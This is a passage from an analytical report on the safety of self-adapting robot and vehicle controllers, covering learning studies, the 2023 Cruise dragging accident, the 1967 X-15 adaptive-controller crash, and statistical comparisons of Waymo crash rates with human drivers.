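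The researchers tested bodily damage in simulation. When they halved the gearing of a random joint in a simple walking figure, it mostly recovered its ability to walk within about two minutes of simulated time, although it still tripped occasionally. They also cut the speed of the motors in one hind leg of a simulated four-legged robot to a third. In nine runs it regained a steady gait after about four minutes on average. In another run the measures never settled, and the system ended the attempt. A real robot would then need some other safe behaviour to fall back on.

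The only physical test used a model car at one-tenth scale. Its controller had learned in simulation, and the system had to detect the move to the real track. The prediction error jumped immediately. The car drove jerkily, came too close to the walls and crashed before its driving settled after about eight minutes. It needed roughly half an hour to match its performance in simulation.

The researchers then put socks on the rear wheels to reduce their grip. The car sometimes spun in corners and its reward fell by about 20 per cent, but the average prediction error hardly changed, because only the prediction of how fast the car was turning had become clearly worse. In a road car, a change like that could be the first sign of ice, but it would be hard to see in the average. If one of 20 readings becomes ten times less accurate, the average error rises by only 45 per cent.

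Making the alarm more sensitive also causes more false alarms, each of which could make a properly working controller start learning for no reason. If the errors followed a bell curve, about one reading in 370 would cross the three-standard-deviation line by chance. At 20 readings a second, that is more than 190 false alarms an hour, so a practical system would presumably wait for several such readings in a row before raising the alarm.

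Domberg and Schildbach deliberately leave out data from before the change, arguing that old experience of good grip would keep the car cornering too fast in socks. This makes sense while the socks are on, but the car has to learn again once they come off. The researchers also recognise that a robot has to make a mistake several times before it learns to avoid it, and call this exploration "most often a dealbreaker" for real use. For a damaged inspection robot, they suggest adapting just enough to reach a safe place and wait for a mechanic, which seems a more realistic use of the method than restoring full performance.

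### Collecting first and retraining later

Physical Intelligence's RECAP method is slower. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) let robots work with a fixed controller, collected a batch of attempts, retrained the controller, and installed the new version. In this report's terms, this is a series of software updates.

People marked each attempt as a success or failure and sometimes took over to show a correction. A value network learned to predict how much longer a task would take, with a large penalty for failure. It then labelled each recorded movement as good or bad, depending on whether the movement had improved this prediction by more than a set amount. The controller trained on all the movements and their labels. At work, it always receives the label "good", so it produces movements like the better ones in its data.

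This lets the controller learn from failures without copying them. Each round also trains the original pretrained model on all the data collected so far, instead of continuing from the previous round's controller. The team found that this helped to avoid drift over several rounds. If one round leaves the controller with a strange behavior, the next round does not start from those parameters, although recordings of the behavior remain in the data.

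Four robots folding T-shirts made 300 attempts in each of two rounds, and output rose by 50 per cent. On more varied laundry and on espresso, output more than doubled and failures fell by about half. In a test that focused on one fault, shirts folded with the collar in the wrong place, two rounds of 600 attempts raised the success rate to 97 per cent. But when the robots assembled boxes, output fell after the first round and doubled after the second. A company that tested each version could have held back the one produced by the first round.

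The review *Physical AI* (2026) points out that the interval between rounds of retraining makes such a test possible. The interval also slows adaptation. A round took about 200 hours of processor time on average, and people had to label attempts and reset the scene.

Wang and colleagues tried their own version of RECAP on AgiBot's robots, with two rounds of about 60 robot-hours each. It scored 0.77 on the long tasks, against 0.91 for AgiBot's method, which updates continuously. This suggests that frequent updates help, but the comparison is not entirely fair because AgiBot's method had also trained on hundreds of hours of failed and exploratory recordings that this version of RECAP did not use.

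### Unsafe events and damage during learning

Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, counted unsafe events while a robot arm learned to plug in a USB connector. These events included pressing too hard and entering a forbidden area around the circuit board. With ordinary reinforcement learning, there were on average 56 events in a three-hour session, or about one every three minutes. With a safety layer there were 15, and the final success rate was 83 per cent instead of 71.

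The safety layer estimates the risk of each proposed movement and how much data supports that estimate. If the risk is too high or there is too little data, a second controller, trained on 200 human recovery demonstrations, moves the arm away. A version that considered only the risk still had 32 unsafe events, so taking account of unfamiliar situations helped a great deal. The layer recognised 82 per cent of unsafe attempts in familiar conditions, but only 57 per cent when there were extra objects on the table and the cables had been rearranged. The two researchers do not claim that the layer guarantees safety, and an unsafe event every 12 minutes would be unacceptable for a robot working beside a person.

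At the unprotected arm's rate, AgiBot's 60 robot-hours would have produced more than 1,100 unsafe events. AgiBot's robots started from a much better controller and may have had far fewer, but nobody outside the company can tell without the missing counts.

| Study | Unsafe events or safety stops | Damage | Near misses | Lost skills | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shithil and Liu | Counted | Not reported | Share of movements that the safety layer replaced | Not reported | Success and speed |
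| Humanoid | Stops became rarer, no number | Not reported | Not reported | A few unpractised skills checked | Success and speed |
| Domberg and Schildbach | Crash described, no count | Not reported | Close approaches described, no count | Loss accepted by design | Reward |
| Wang and colleagues | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Only the practised tasks tested | Success and speed |
| Amin and colleagues | Not reported | Damage to boxes considered when judging success | Not reported | Not reported | Success and speed |

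Descriptions of single mishaps add a little evidence. *The Open Ant* (2026) reports that a walking robot gradually wore holes in its feet as it learned. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), an AI agent wrote programs for several robots. One robot swung its base into a cabinet, another hit a camera with its elbow, and a heavy bucket overloaded a wrist. After each mishap the agent added a rule, such as to check, before a turn, the area that the base will sweep. A person can read such a rule, unlike a change to millions of parameters, but the agent added each one only after something had gone wrong.

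*Physical AI* recommends that every evaluation include the number of safety incidents and how often people intervened. Nguyen and colleagues would also include how much performance drops temporarily during adaptation and any safety skill that an update weakens. They find no standard test for either.

### Whether learning erases old skills

How much a model forgets depends heavily on its training data. *RECALL* (2026) retrained VLA models on demonstrations of how to recover from failures. Success on tasks that the model was supposed to retain was 56.4 per cent when the training used only these new recordings, and 95.6 per cent when it also included the old ones. On the new tasks, success was 0.4 per cent with the new recordings alone and 49.2 per cent with the mixture. Engineers who want to fix one fault quickly might well be tempted to train only on examples of it.

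*Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) also found severe forgetting when a model learned from one set of real demonstrations after another. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), however, found that large pretrained models keep their skills much better than small ones trained from scratch, and that training on a new task together with stored data from earlier tasks sometimes improves the old skills.

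Reusing old data may not be enough to preserve a robot's skills when it learns by trial and error. *ACCRUE* (2026) trained a VLA model on a series of tasks with reinforcement learning. The final success rate across the tasks was 61 per cent with ordinary reuse of old experience and 96 per cent with the paper's own method. A large pretrained model can therefore still lose skills, so engineers have to test for losses after each period of learning.

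Humanoid ran some of these tests. A robot that had practised only with bottles also became faster with snack cans and, to a lesser extent, with soft bags. It still followed instructions about which arm to use, although it had not practised that either. These skills are close to the practised ones and easy to test, so they were perhaps the least likely to disappear unnoticed. A stronger test would cover behaviour the robot rarely needs, such as what it does when a person reaches into the tote.

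## Accidents in which the correction did the harm

Most studies of robots that learn at work leave out collisions and damage, whereas accident investigators start from the harm and work backwards. We can't learn from their reports how often the same correction worked well, but we can learn in detail how it went wrong. Investigators have reconstructed two such accidents almost second by second: the crash of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco in 2023 and the loss of an X-15 rocket plane in 1967. The X-15 is relevant here, although it was an aircraft, because its flight controller adjusted itself during the flight.

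### What the Cruise car sensed

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver waited side by side at a red light. When the light changed, both drove across the junction towards a crosswalk, where a woman was crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her without braking, and its driver later fled. She tumbled over its bonnet and roof and landed in front of the Cruise car.

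Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes and published the findings in a filing with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). The safety engineer Philip Koopman combined those findings with a law firm's report on the company's conduct in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024). The timeline below follows his account and counts from the moment the Cruise car hit the woman.

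| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk. The car is travelling at about 5.5 miles per hour. |
| −5.3 | She leaves the car's lane. The car has reached about 13.5 miles per hour. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 miles per hour. |
| −0.78 | She lands in the car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it. |
| −0.25 | The car starts to brake and steer to the right. |
| 0 | The car's front bumper hits her at 18.6 miles per hour. |
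| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop. |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again to pull over. |
| 5.8 | The car registers a mismatch between its wheels and begins to stop. |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, about 20 feet further on. |

The car had tracked the woman for more than half a minute. A neural network correctly predicted that she would be out of the car's lane in time, so the car kept accelerating while she was still in front of it. Koopman objects that California law requires drivers to slow down or take other action to protect a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and that a faster car has less time to react to a surprise.

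Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit the woman, the paths the car predicted for them were consistent with a collision. The planning software did not take this into account because it checked only whether either of them would cross the car's own path.

After the first impact, the car tracked her only intermittently. It eventually braked because it detected an object ahead, but it no longer identified that object as the pedestrian it had been tracking.

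Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided her if it had braked as soon as she landed in its lane, but it braked about half a second later. A driver who reacted to the Nissan's collision would have had roughly 2.1 seconds to start braking in time. Exponent gives 2 to 3 seconds as the usual reaction time to an unexpected hazard at night, so only a quick driver could have avoided her. Exponent's conclusion that a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too seems fair, but the margin is small.

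### Why the car moved again

After detecting the collision, the software used the object's tracked position just before impact to determine which side of the car it had struck. The laser scanners that supplied this position detected only the woman's raised leg, which was bent outwards towards the next lane, because the car's own body hid the rest of her. The software therefore placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact.

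This conclusion determined the car's response. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, while a side collision triggered what Cruise called an outermost lane stop, in which the car pulls over to the edge of the road. The car was already in the outermost lane and had no need to move, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the spot as a stopping place. The car would probably have stayed where it was if either the diagnosis or the map had been right.

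The vehicle stood still for about a twentieth of a second and then dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour. One of its cameras showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but did not identify or track them.

Her body resisted the car's motion, and a wheel began to spin. Two seconds later, the accumulated difference between the left rear wheel and the others put the car into a "degraded state", its category for faults that limit its ability to drive. This made the car stop. According to Koopman, it might otherwise have dragged her as far as 100 feet.

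The car also made a wrong diagnosis before the second stop, treating a trapped person as a problem with its own driving. This time the mistake did no harm, since stopping is the right response to either problem.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The parts appear to have worked as designed, but the design did not cover this situation. Koopman uses the safety engineers' term "functional insufficiency" for such cases and argues that looking only for broken components would miss them.

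### Pulling over as a default

Cruise designed the manoeuvre to bring the car to a minimal risk condition away from traffic. Koopman points out that the industry standard, SAE J3016, requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, the risk doesn't have to be the lowest available. The Cruise car had stopped after 1.78 seconds, but it then moved again to find a better place to stop.

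A car stopped in traffic is also dangerous, and San Francisco officials had already complained about Cruise cars blocking roads and getting in the way of emergency crews. Koopman suspects that this criticism influenced the design.

But the harm from moving can be far greater than the harm from waiting. Let p be the probability that someone is trapped, D the harm of dragging that person, and B the harm of blocking the road for a minute. Moving causes less expected harm only if

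p × D < B

If dragging someone is 10,000 times as bad as blocking the road, the car should move only if the probability that it would drag someone is below one in 10,000. The Cruise car had just hit something that was not a vehicle, and its collision software treats every such object as a possible person. A twentieth of a second after stopping, the car had little basis for putting the probability that low.

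Better recognition of pedestrians would not have solved this problem, because the car's response depended on where it located the woman. Exponent found that the car's failure to classify her consistently did not affect its response, since the software already assumed that it might have hit a person. A car that correctly recognised a pedestrian but located her at its side would still have pulled over.

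Koopman argues that a car should know the position of every nearby pedestrian, including anyone underneath it, before it moves after a collision. He also recommends that the car wait briefly for remote staff to connect. In San Francisco, remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. Two of them later said it had moved after the first impact. If the car had waited just over three seconds after its first stop, a remote worker would have been connected, but would have needed more time to understand the scene.

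A rule that a car must never move after a collision would cause other accidents. On a motorway, a car that stopped in its lane after a light scrape could be in more danger than one that pulled over. Waiting for a person to check remotely is a sensible compromise in a city, provided that the connection works and the cameras show enough of the area around the wheels. Waiting is harder to justify where traffic is approaching at high speed.

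### What changed at Cruise

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. On 2 November, Cruise reported the dragging to the federal road safety regulator and recalled 950 vehicles. The chief executive resigned, and the company cut about a quarter of its workforce.

Cruise had kept its other cars on the road until the suspension. The chief executive had called the crash an "extremely rare event", and the sequence as a whole probably was. But other cars with the same software would presumably have pulled over after the same misreading, and no one, including Cruise, could say how many different collisions might cause it. Koopman argues that Cruise should have paused the fleet while it found out.

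Cruise was also slow to tell others about the dragging. More than 100 employees knew about it before the company met regulators on 3 October. Staff intended to let a video show it and did not mention it themselves, but connection problems kept some officials from seeing the video properly. Cruise's first two written reports to the federal regulator left the dragging out. A regulator relying on them would have classified the accident as one in which the car braked, hit someone and stopped.

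Cruise paid for Exponent's analysis and supplied the data, and large parts of the published version are blacked out. Smith complains in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that Cruise concealed even the number of cameras on the car. He also objects to summarizing the crash as "a driverless car dragged a pedestrian", because that leaves out the human driver who hit the woman first and fled. Still, some of the most damaging findings, such as the misplaced side impact and the wrong map, are easier to believe because they come from a consultancy that Cruise hired.

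The car had at least one learned component, the network that predicted how others would move. The choice between an emergency stop and pulling over looks more like a hand-written rule, because Exponent describes a ranking of collisions by severity, with a set response to each. The correction that did the harm was a recovery action, and Exponent does not describe any part of the system that learned during the trip.

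### How the X-15 adjusted its own controller

A B-52 bomber carried the X-15 to about 45,000 feet and released it. The rocket plane then climbed to the edge of space, where the air is too thin for the tail to steer, and glided back through thickening air. To stop a given rotation, the tail had to move much farther in thin air than in thick air. The amount of tail movement per unit of unwanted rotation is called the gain.

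The pilot could select the gains on the first two X-15s, but the third had an electronic controller, the MH-96, that set its own. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains how it did this. The MH-96 raised the gain until the tail began to oscillate slightly, which showed that the loop was close to instability. It then adjusted the gain to keep this oscillation below a preset size. As the air thickened and the tail became more effective, the oscillation grew and the controller reduced the gain, without having to measure the air.

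The product of the gain and the tail's effectiveness plays the same role as g in the steering example, where the loop settles only if g is below a certain value. If the tail becomes five times as effective, the gain must fall to a fifth to keep the product the same. A controller that lowers its gain too slowly becomes unstable, and the MH-96 had very little margin for delay because its designers wanted the highest possible gain at all times.

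*Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, by the NASA engineers Thompson and Welsh, describes two ways the controller could set its gain wrongly. Turbulence, electrical noise or the pilot's own movements could contain vibrations at the frequency the controller monitored. It responded to these as it would to oscillation and reduced the gain too far, which weakened its control. A large, slow signal could push the electronics to their limit and hide the real oscillation, so the controller raised the gain too far. The tail then swung harder until it was moving as fast as its actuators allowed, and the swinging sustained itself.

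The second fault was especially dangerous on the X-15 because the same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll. If pitch corrections used all the available movement, none remained for roll. NASA describes two flights on which a pilot briefly lost roll control in this way.

Even so, in 65 flights the MH-96 had only two lasting failures that affected its performance, and a pilot noticed just one of them. Pilots considered it better than the fixed system outside the atmosphere and during re-entry. The gain was wrong most of the time, but usually by too little for a pilot to notice. Pilots' satisfaction was therefore a poor measure of how close the controller was to instability.

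### The last flight of the third X-15

Air Force Major Michael Adams flew the aircraft on 15 November 1967. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, reconstruct the flight from radio messages and recorded data. A minute after release, an electric motor in a wingtip experiment began to arc. The resulting noise spread through the aircraft's electrical system and lasted nearly three minutes.

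The MH-96 repeatedly responded to the noise as if it were oscillation and reduced its gain. This would have been the right correction if the tail had been oscillating, but here it weakened control of the aircraft. The small steering rockets also worked only intermittently. The low gain may well have been the reason, because the MH-96 switched the rockets on and off according to its gain.

Adams reported warning lights for his flight computer and instruments within 90 seconds of release. He continued a full programme of experiments while the aircraft's nose drifted slowly to the right. Ground controllers, whose own data had become erratic, repeatedly told him that he was on course. About three minutes into the flight, he switched to controlling the rockets directly with a separate stick. He was supposed to turn off the MH-96 when he did this, but the evidence indicates that he forgot.

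The aircraft was at 230,000 feet and flying at nearly five times the speed of sound when it went out of control, according to *The X-15 3-65 Accident*. Adams reported a spin, and half a minute later the aircraft came out of it upside down in a steep dive. Within seven seconds the MH-96 began swinging the control surfaces from one limit to the other at their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that, and Adams died.

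The controller therefore erred in opposite directions. During the climb, it treated noise as a sign of excessive gain and lowered the gain until its corrections were too weak. After the spin, its corrections were too strong and too late for the actuators to carry out. The MH-96 had fixed upper and lower limits on its gain, a standard safeguard for adaptive controllers, but an upper limit high enough for the near-vacuum at high altitude was far too high for the denser air below.

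### How much the controller was to blame

The original accident board focused mainly on Adams's actions. It judged that he had confused two indications on his display and turned the aircraft sideways just before re-entry, possibly because of distraction or vertigo. NASA (2015) gives more weight to the electrical trouble, which made his instruments unreliable and may have disoriented him.

Barshi and colleagues spread the responsibility more widely. They conclude that the arcing motor started the accident and that managers should have required a test of the equipment before it flew. The main instrument had two modes that were easy to confuse, and Adams had no reliable backup once the flight computer failed. They think he could very probably have returned safely if the ground controllers had ended the mission at the first clear signs of trouble. They found no evidence that disorientation affected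 his flying during the climb or the experiments, but this does not rule out disorientation later in the flight.

They are more definite about the controller's part in the break-up. They attribute the break-up to the loads from the swinging control surfaces, and believe that turning off the MH-96 would probably have prevented the swinging. NASA's account from 1971 differs slightly. In that account, the overloaded controller could no longer damp the aircraft's own motions, which continued until the forces exceeded what the structure could bear. In both accounts, the aircraft had come out of the spin before the controller's failure caused or allowed the break-up.

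In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the circumstances with a detailed simulation of the aircraft and the original MH-96. The evidence as a whole supports giving the controller a fairly large share of the blame for the accident, but not for starting it. With working instruments, a pilot might have managed despite the weak control. A working controller might also have given a confused pilot time to recover.

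The changes after the crash mostly reflected the earlier diagnosis. They included a heading indicator in the control room and vertigo screening for pilots, according to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*. Both measures were sensible, but neither would have stopped a controller from misreading electrical noise. The crash had destroyed the only X-15 with an MH-96, and the programme made its last flight less than a year later.

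### Corrections that suit the wrong problem

Pulling over is reasonable after a light side collision, as is reducing the gain when a tail oscillates. These corrections did harm in the two accidents because each machine had misdiagnosed the problem. The event that called for a correction had also degraded the measurements used for the diagnosis. The woman was too close for the car's scanners to detect her properly, and the noise that disturbed the X-15 reached the controller meant to keep it steady. Engineers who test a diagnosis only with clean data will probably overestimate how well it works in an emergency.

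Other information could have exposed both mistakes. The Cruise car's camera had captured the woman's legs, and one of the car's wheels was spinning. On the X-15, warning lights were on, and the altitude and speed it transmitted differed from the radar readings. Neither machine used this evidence to check its diagnosis. A simple improvement would be to check whether a correction is having the expected effect and to stop if it isn't. The Cruise car did this crudely by stopping when its wheel speeds differed, but only about four seconds after it started moving.

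The same question applies to factory robots that retreat after a collision. Pulling back reduces the force when a robot arm has pressed too hard on a part, but it could injure someone whose sleeve is caught in the gripper. The arm at Humanoid reverses its recent path in response to a force at the wrist, which may not distinguish the two cases. Misread sensors also led to the collisions at Longcheer, but it is unclear from Zhang's account whether a correction was responsible.

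Neither accident involved a large neural network that retrained itself while it worked. The Cruise car combined a learned prediction with an apparently fixed recovery rule. The MH-96 did adjust itself in flight, but it changed only a few gains, using a rule that engineers had written. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call the X-15 crash the only aerospace flight accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control. That is only mildly reassuring, because few such vehicles have carried people.

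A robotaxi that learned from its own trips might not have learned much from the San Francisco crash, because its automatic record would have contained a side collision, a pull-over and a wheel problem, with no sign that it had dragged anyone. Training on that record could even have taught it to pull over faster. People had to examine photographs, video and the marks on the road to establish that the car should have stayed where it was.

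## Crash records, failure counts and simulation

Crash statistics leave out nearly all of the detail in an accident report, but they can show how often a whole fleet hurts people.

### Waymo's crash rate

US companies must report their automated cars' crashes to the federal road safety regulator, but not the miles the cars drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. It is the only company whose driverless crash rate outsiders can calculate, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a press release from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Waymo's published results cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

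| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The figures include crashes that were other people's fault. The first row is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected from the benchmark. If crashes happen independently at a steady rate, three crashes are consistent with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 over that distance (a 95 per cent confidence interval), so the true reduction could be between 85 and 99 per cent. Waymo had about 183 crashes causing injuries of any kind, compared with 1,024 expected from the benchmark, and the same calculation gives a reduction of 79 to 85 per cent.

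These intervals account only for chance. The human benchmark could also be wrong, and more driving would not correct that error. Waymo builds this benchmark from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excludes freeways, and then makes two adjustments.

The first correction is for unreported crashes. Drivers fail to report an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to match. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 per million miles and the reduction would be 74 per cent instead of 82. In September 2026 Waymo called its data "unequivocal" and said at least 841 people had avoided injury. Without the correction, the figure would be about 510.

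The second adjustment accounts for location by weighting the human crash rate in each part of a city by the miles Waymo's cars drive there, since people crash more often in dense districts. Waymo cannot adjust for time of day in the same way because the human mileage data are annual averages.

Waymo's own researchers developed much of this method in papers such as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues). An outside study, *Rise of the machines*, followed in July 2026. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, who wrote it, work for the insurance institute, which auto insurers fund. They read reports of 736 crashes from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each crash. They counted 159 as reportable or possibly reportable, and 64 of these involved Waymo cars without a human driver.

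Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles in that period, which ended in December 2024. They had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. That rate is 68 per cent lower (95 per cent confidence interval, 60 to 75 per cent). Injury crashes were 81 per cent less frequent.

Teoh and colleagues' count may be slightly low, although they consider it cautious. The companies mentioned police involvement in their reports of 16 per cent of the crashes that the team judged not reportable, 42 per cent of the doubtful ones and 68 per cent of the reportable ones. These add up to about 180 crashes, 13 per cent more than the team counted. If Waymo's driverless crashes followed the same pattern, the reduction would be about 64 per cent. However, police may be more likely to come out for a robotaxi than for an ordinary car.

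The results for San Francisco depend heavily on the benchmark. The institute found that Waymo's cars had 35 per cent fewer crashes there than human drivers, but it counted 25 Waymo crashes, so the true figure could be from about 4 to 58 per cent. Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in the city. Its benchmark is 6.71 human injury crashes per million miles, while the institute's is 1.27. The institute used the whole urban area, including Oakland and quieter suburbs, and did not correct for unreported crashes. Waymo's comparison is probably closer to the streets its cars use, but it relies on more modelling. Both found that Waymo's cars had a lower crash rate than human drivers, which is more important than the exact percentage.

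### Empty cars, remote helpers and crashes without contact

Empty robotaxis have no passengers to injure, which lowers the share of their crashes that cause injuries. Koopman says in Zipper's *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026) that about half of Waymo's mileage in California is driven empty. Doyeon Jang estimated the effect in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). Among the crashes compared, 28 per cent of those involving driverless cars injured someone, against 66 per cent for human drivers. Counting only driverless cars with passengers raised the driverless figure to 44 per cent, so empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap.

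The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, a reply to Zipper, points to airbags, which deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. Crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by about as much as injury crashes did. This is good evidence that empty seats don't explain most of the improvement, although they must explain some of it.

Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that he had seen no unbiased analysis and that researchers lacked the raw data. Waymo replied that it publishes its crash and location data, and the insurance institute's study has since partly answered his objection. The institute still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage and descriptions of the crashes. No one outside the company knows how often remote staff help a car, and the safety record combines cars that got out of difficulty with their advice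 and cars that did so alone.

Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects that the institute counted only collisions, so the study missed cars that blocked emergency vehicles or drove past stopped school buses. Waymo's figures do include crashes in which another vehicle hits a stopped Waymo car. They exclude crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo car, because police databases would not list it as a crashed vehicle. If a Waymo car stopped in a lane after a fault and two other cars collided while avoiding it, the comparison would omit that crash.

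Little is known about other fleets. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that inconsistent data leave no common way to compare companies' safety claims. Doyeon Jang worked around the lack of mileage data by comparing the types of crash instead of their frequency. In rear-end crashes above a certain severity, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind, while for human drivers the two numbers are equal. Without the dominant operator, the figure was 14, but with a confidence interval from 0 to 45. This suggests that the other fleets are hit from behind more often than they hit the vehicle ahead, but it doesn't show whether they crash often.

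### What injury records say about factory robots

Factories have no comparable record. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths by searching official case descriptions for keywords. Most involved stationary robots that struck a worker while moving under their own power, often during maintenance. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) found 77 robot accidents, with 93 injuries, among the severe injuries that employers reported to the US workplace safety agency between 2015 and 2022. Stationary robots mostly caused finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso, and mobile robots mostly fractured legs and feet.

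Neither set of records identifies learned controllers. The entries describe the injury, the event and the equipment, but have no field for how the robot's controller was made or whether it was still changing. They also omit the hours robots worked near people, so nobody can turn the counts into a rate. An injury caused by a learned controller's retry would probably be recorded as a worker struck by a robot, like most of the others.

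### How many trials a rare failure demands

Companies that want to show that a factory robot rarely fails therefore have to count trials themselves. Suppose it fails with probability p on each attempt, independently of the others. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value at which this chance is only 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Humanoid's tote-lifting robot would therefore need 3,000 attempts without a failure to show a reliability of 99.9 per cent. With one failure it would need about 4,700 attempts, and with two about 6,300.

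Neuromeka's two failures in 324 operations give a two-sided 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.07 to 2.2 per cent for the failure rate. At the upper end, about one motor in 15 would have a bad joint. Both failures involved black cables, and the upper limit for those 108 cables alone is about 6.5 per cent.

Real attempts are rarely fully independent. If a fault appears only with a certain batch of cables, 3,000 insertions using cables from one good batch provide almost no information about it. Spreading the same number of attempts over several batches, shifts and robots would give much better evidence.

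The same formula gives the distance a fleet would have to drive without a single event to show that it is no worse than human drivers. The death rate below is the national rate used in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study. The other rates are Waymo's benchmarks.

| Event | Human rate | Miles needed without an event |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 per million miles | 0.8 million |
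| Serious injury or death | 0.21 per million miles | 14 million |
| Death | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million |

Waymo's cars have now driven almost 275 million miles. By January 2026 they had been involved in two fatal crashes, although other drivers appear to have caused both. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, divided the 127 million miles in Waymo's data at the time by two and got 63.5 million, which is worse than the 80 million miles per death for American drivers in general.

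The Argument objects that this compares different things. Fatal crashes often involve several vehicles, so human-driven vehicles average only about 56 million miles for each fatal crash they are involved in. At that rate, Waymo vehicles would have been expected to be in 2.3 fatal crashes, and they were in two. Koopman divides each death among the vehicles involved, which gives Waymo 0.47 deaths. The Argument is right about the units but, as it acknowledges, two crashes are not useful evidence about deaths under either method.

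Waymo also says it cannot yet draw statistical conclusions about fatal crashes alone. Koopman estimated in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that this would take a billion miles, and he told Zipper it would take about two billion. At the national rate, there would be about 11 deaths in a billion miles. A fleet would need five or fewer deaths over that distance to claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that it is better than the national rate.

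### How much old evidence survives an update

Waymo's total combines many software versions, but all these calculations treat the fleet as one unchanging driver. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update, because bad software could make a car dangerous overnight. Liu also doubts that pooling the records of versions 1.0 to 3.0 makes sense.

Waymo replies that splitting the miles by version would weaken the statistics, that recent versions account for most of the miles, and that safety researchers routinely group different versions of a technology such as automatic braking. It relies on a separate assessment of each release to show that it is safe.

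Resetting the mileage count for a new version would delay evidence about some outcomes more than others. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives Waymo's mileage in four cities as 170.7 million by December 2025. By June 2026 the total for the same cities had reached about 263 million, an increase of about 3.5 million miles a week. At that pace, a new version would need four weeks without a serious injury to show that it was no worse than human drivers on serious injuries, and about a year and a half without a death to show the same for deaths.

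Waymo could notice a broad decline in safety sooner. A software version that doubled the rate of injury crashes would lead to about 19 in four weeks, compared with the usual nine or so. But if an update introduced a fault that killed someone once in 50 million miles, the fleet would probably drive for months before the first death, and Waymo might have updated the software several times by then.

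The argument for counting miles driven before an update is that an update usually leaves most of the machine unchanged. The sensors, brakes and remote staff stay the same, and the controller still handles most of the same situations well. A long record is also evidence about the company's process for releasing software. If 50 releases in a row were safe, the formula above would put the upper limit on the share of unsafe releases at about 6 per cent. That is reassuring about the process, but a risk of up to 6 per cent is still high for the next release.

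The case for starting again is that a small change can affect behaviour far from the part engineers meant to fix. In December 2025 Waymo issued a recall because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, suggested a faulty update might be responsible. Waymo did not directly address that possibility when Zipper asked.

A compromise is to give old miles a reduced weight:

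effective miles = new miles + w × old miles

where w lies between 0 and 1. With w = 0.1, 260 million old miles count as 26 million. That is enough to keep some confidence about serious injuries but far too little for deaths. The difficulty is choosing w. The old crash record can't supply it, because the record shows how the old version behaved and not how much the new one differs. Engineers need evidence about the change itself, such as both versions' responses to the same situations. A weight close to 1 may be reasonable for a corrected map label, but hardly for a retrained planning network.

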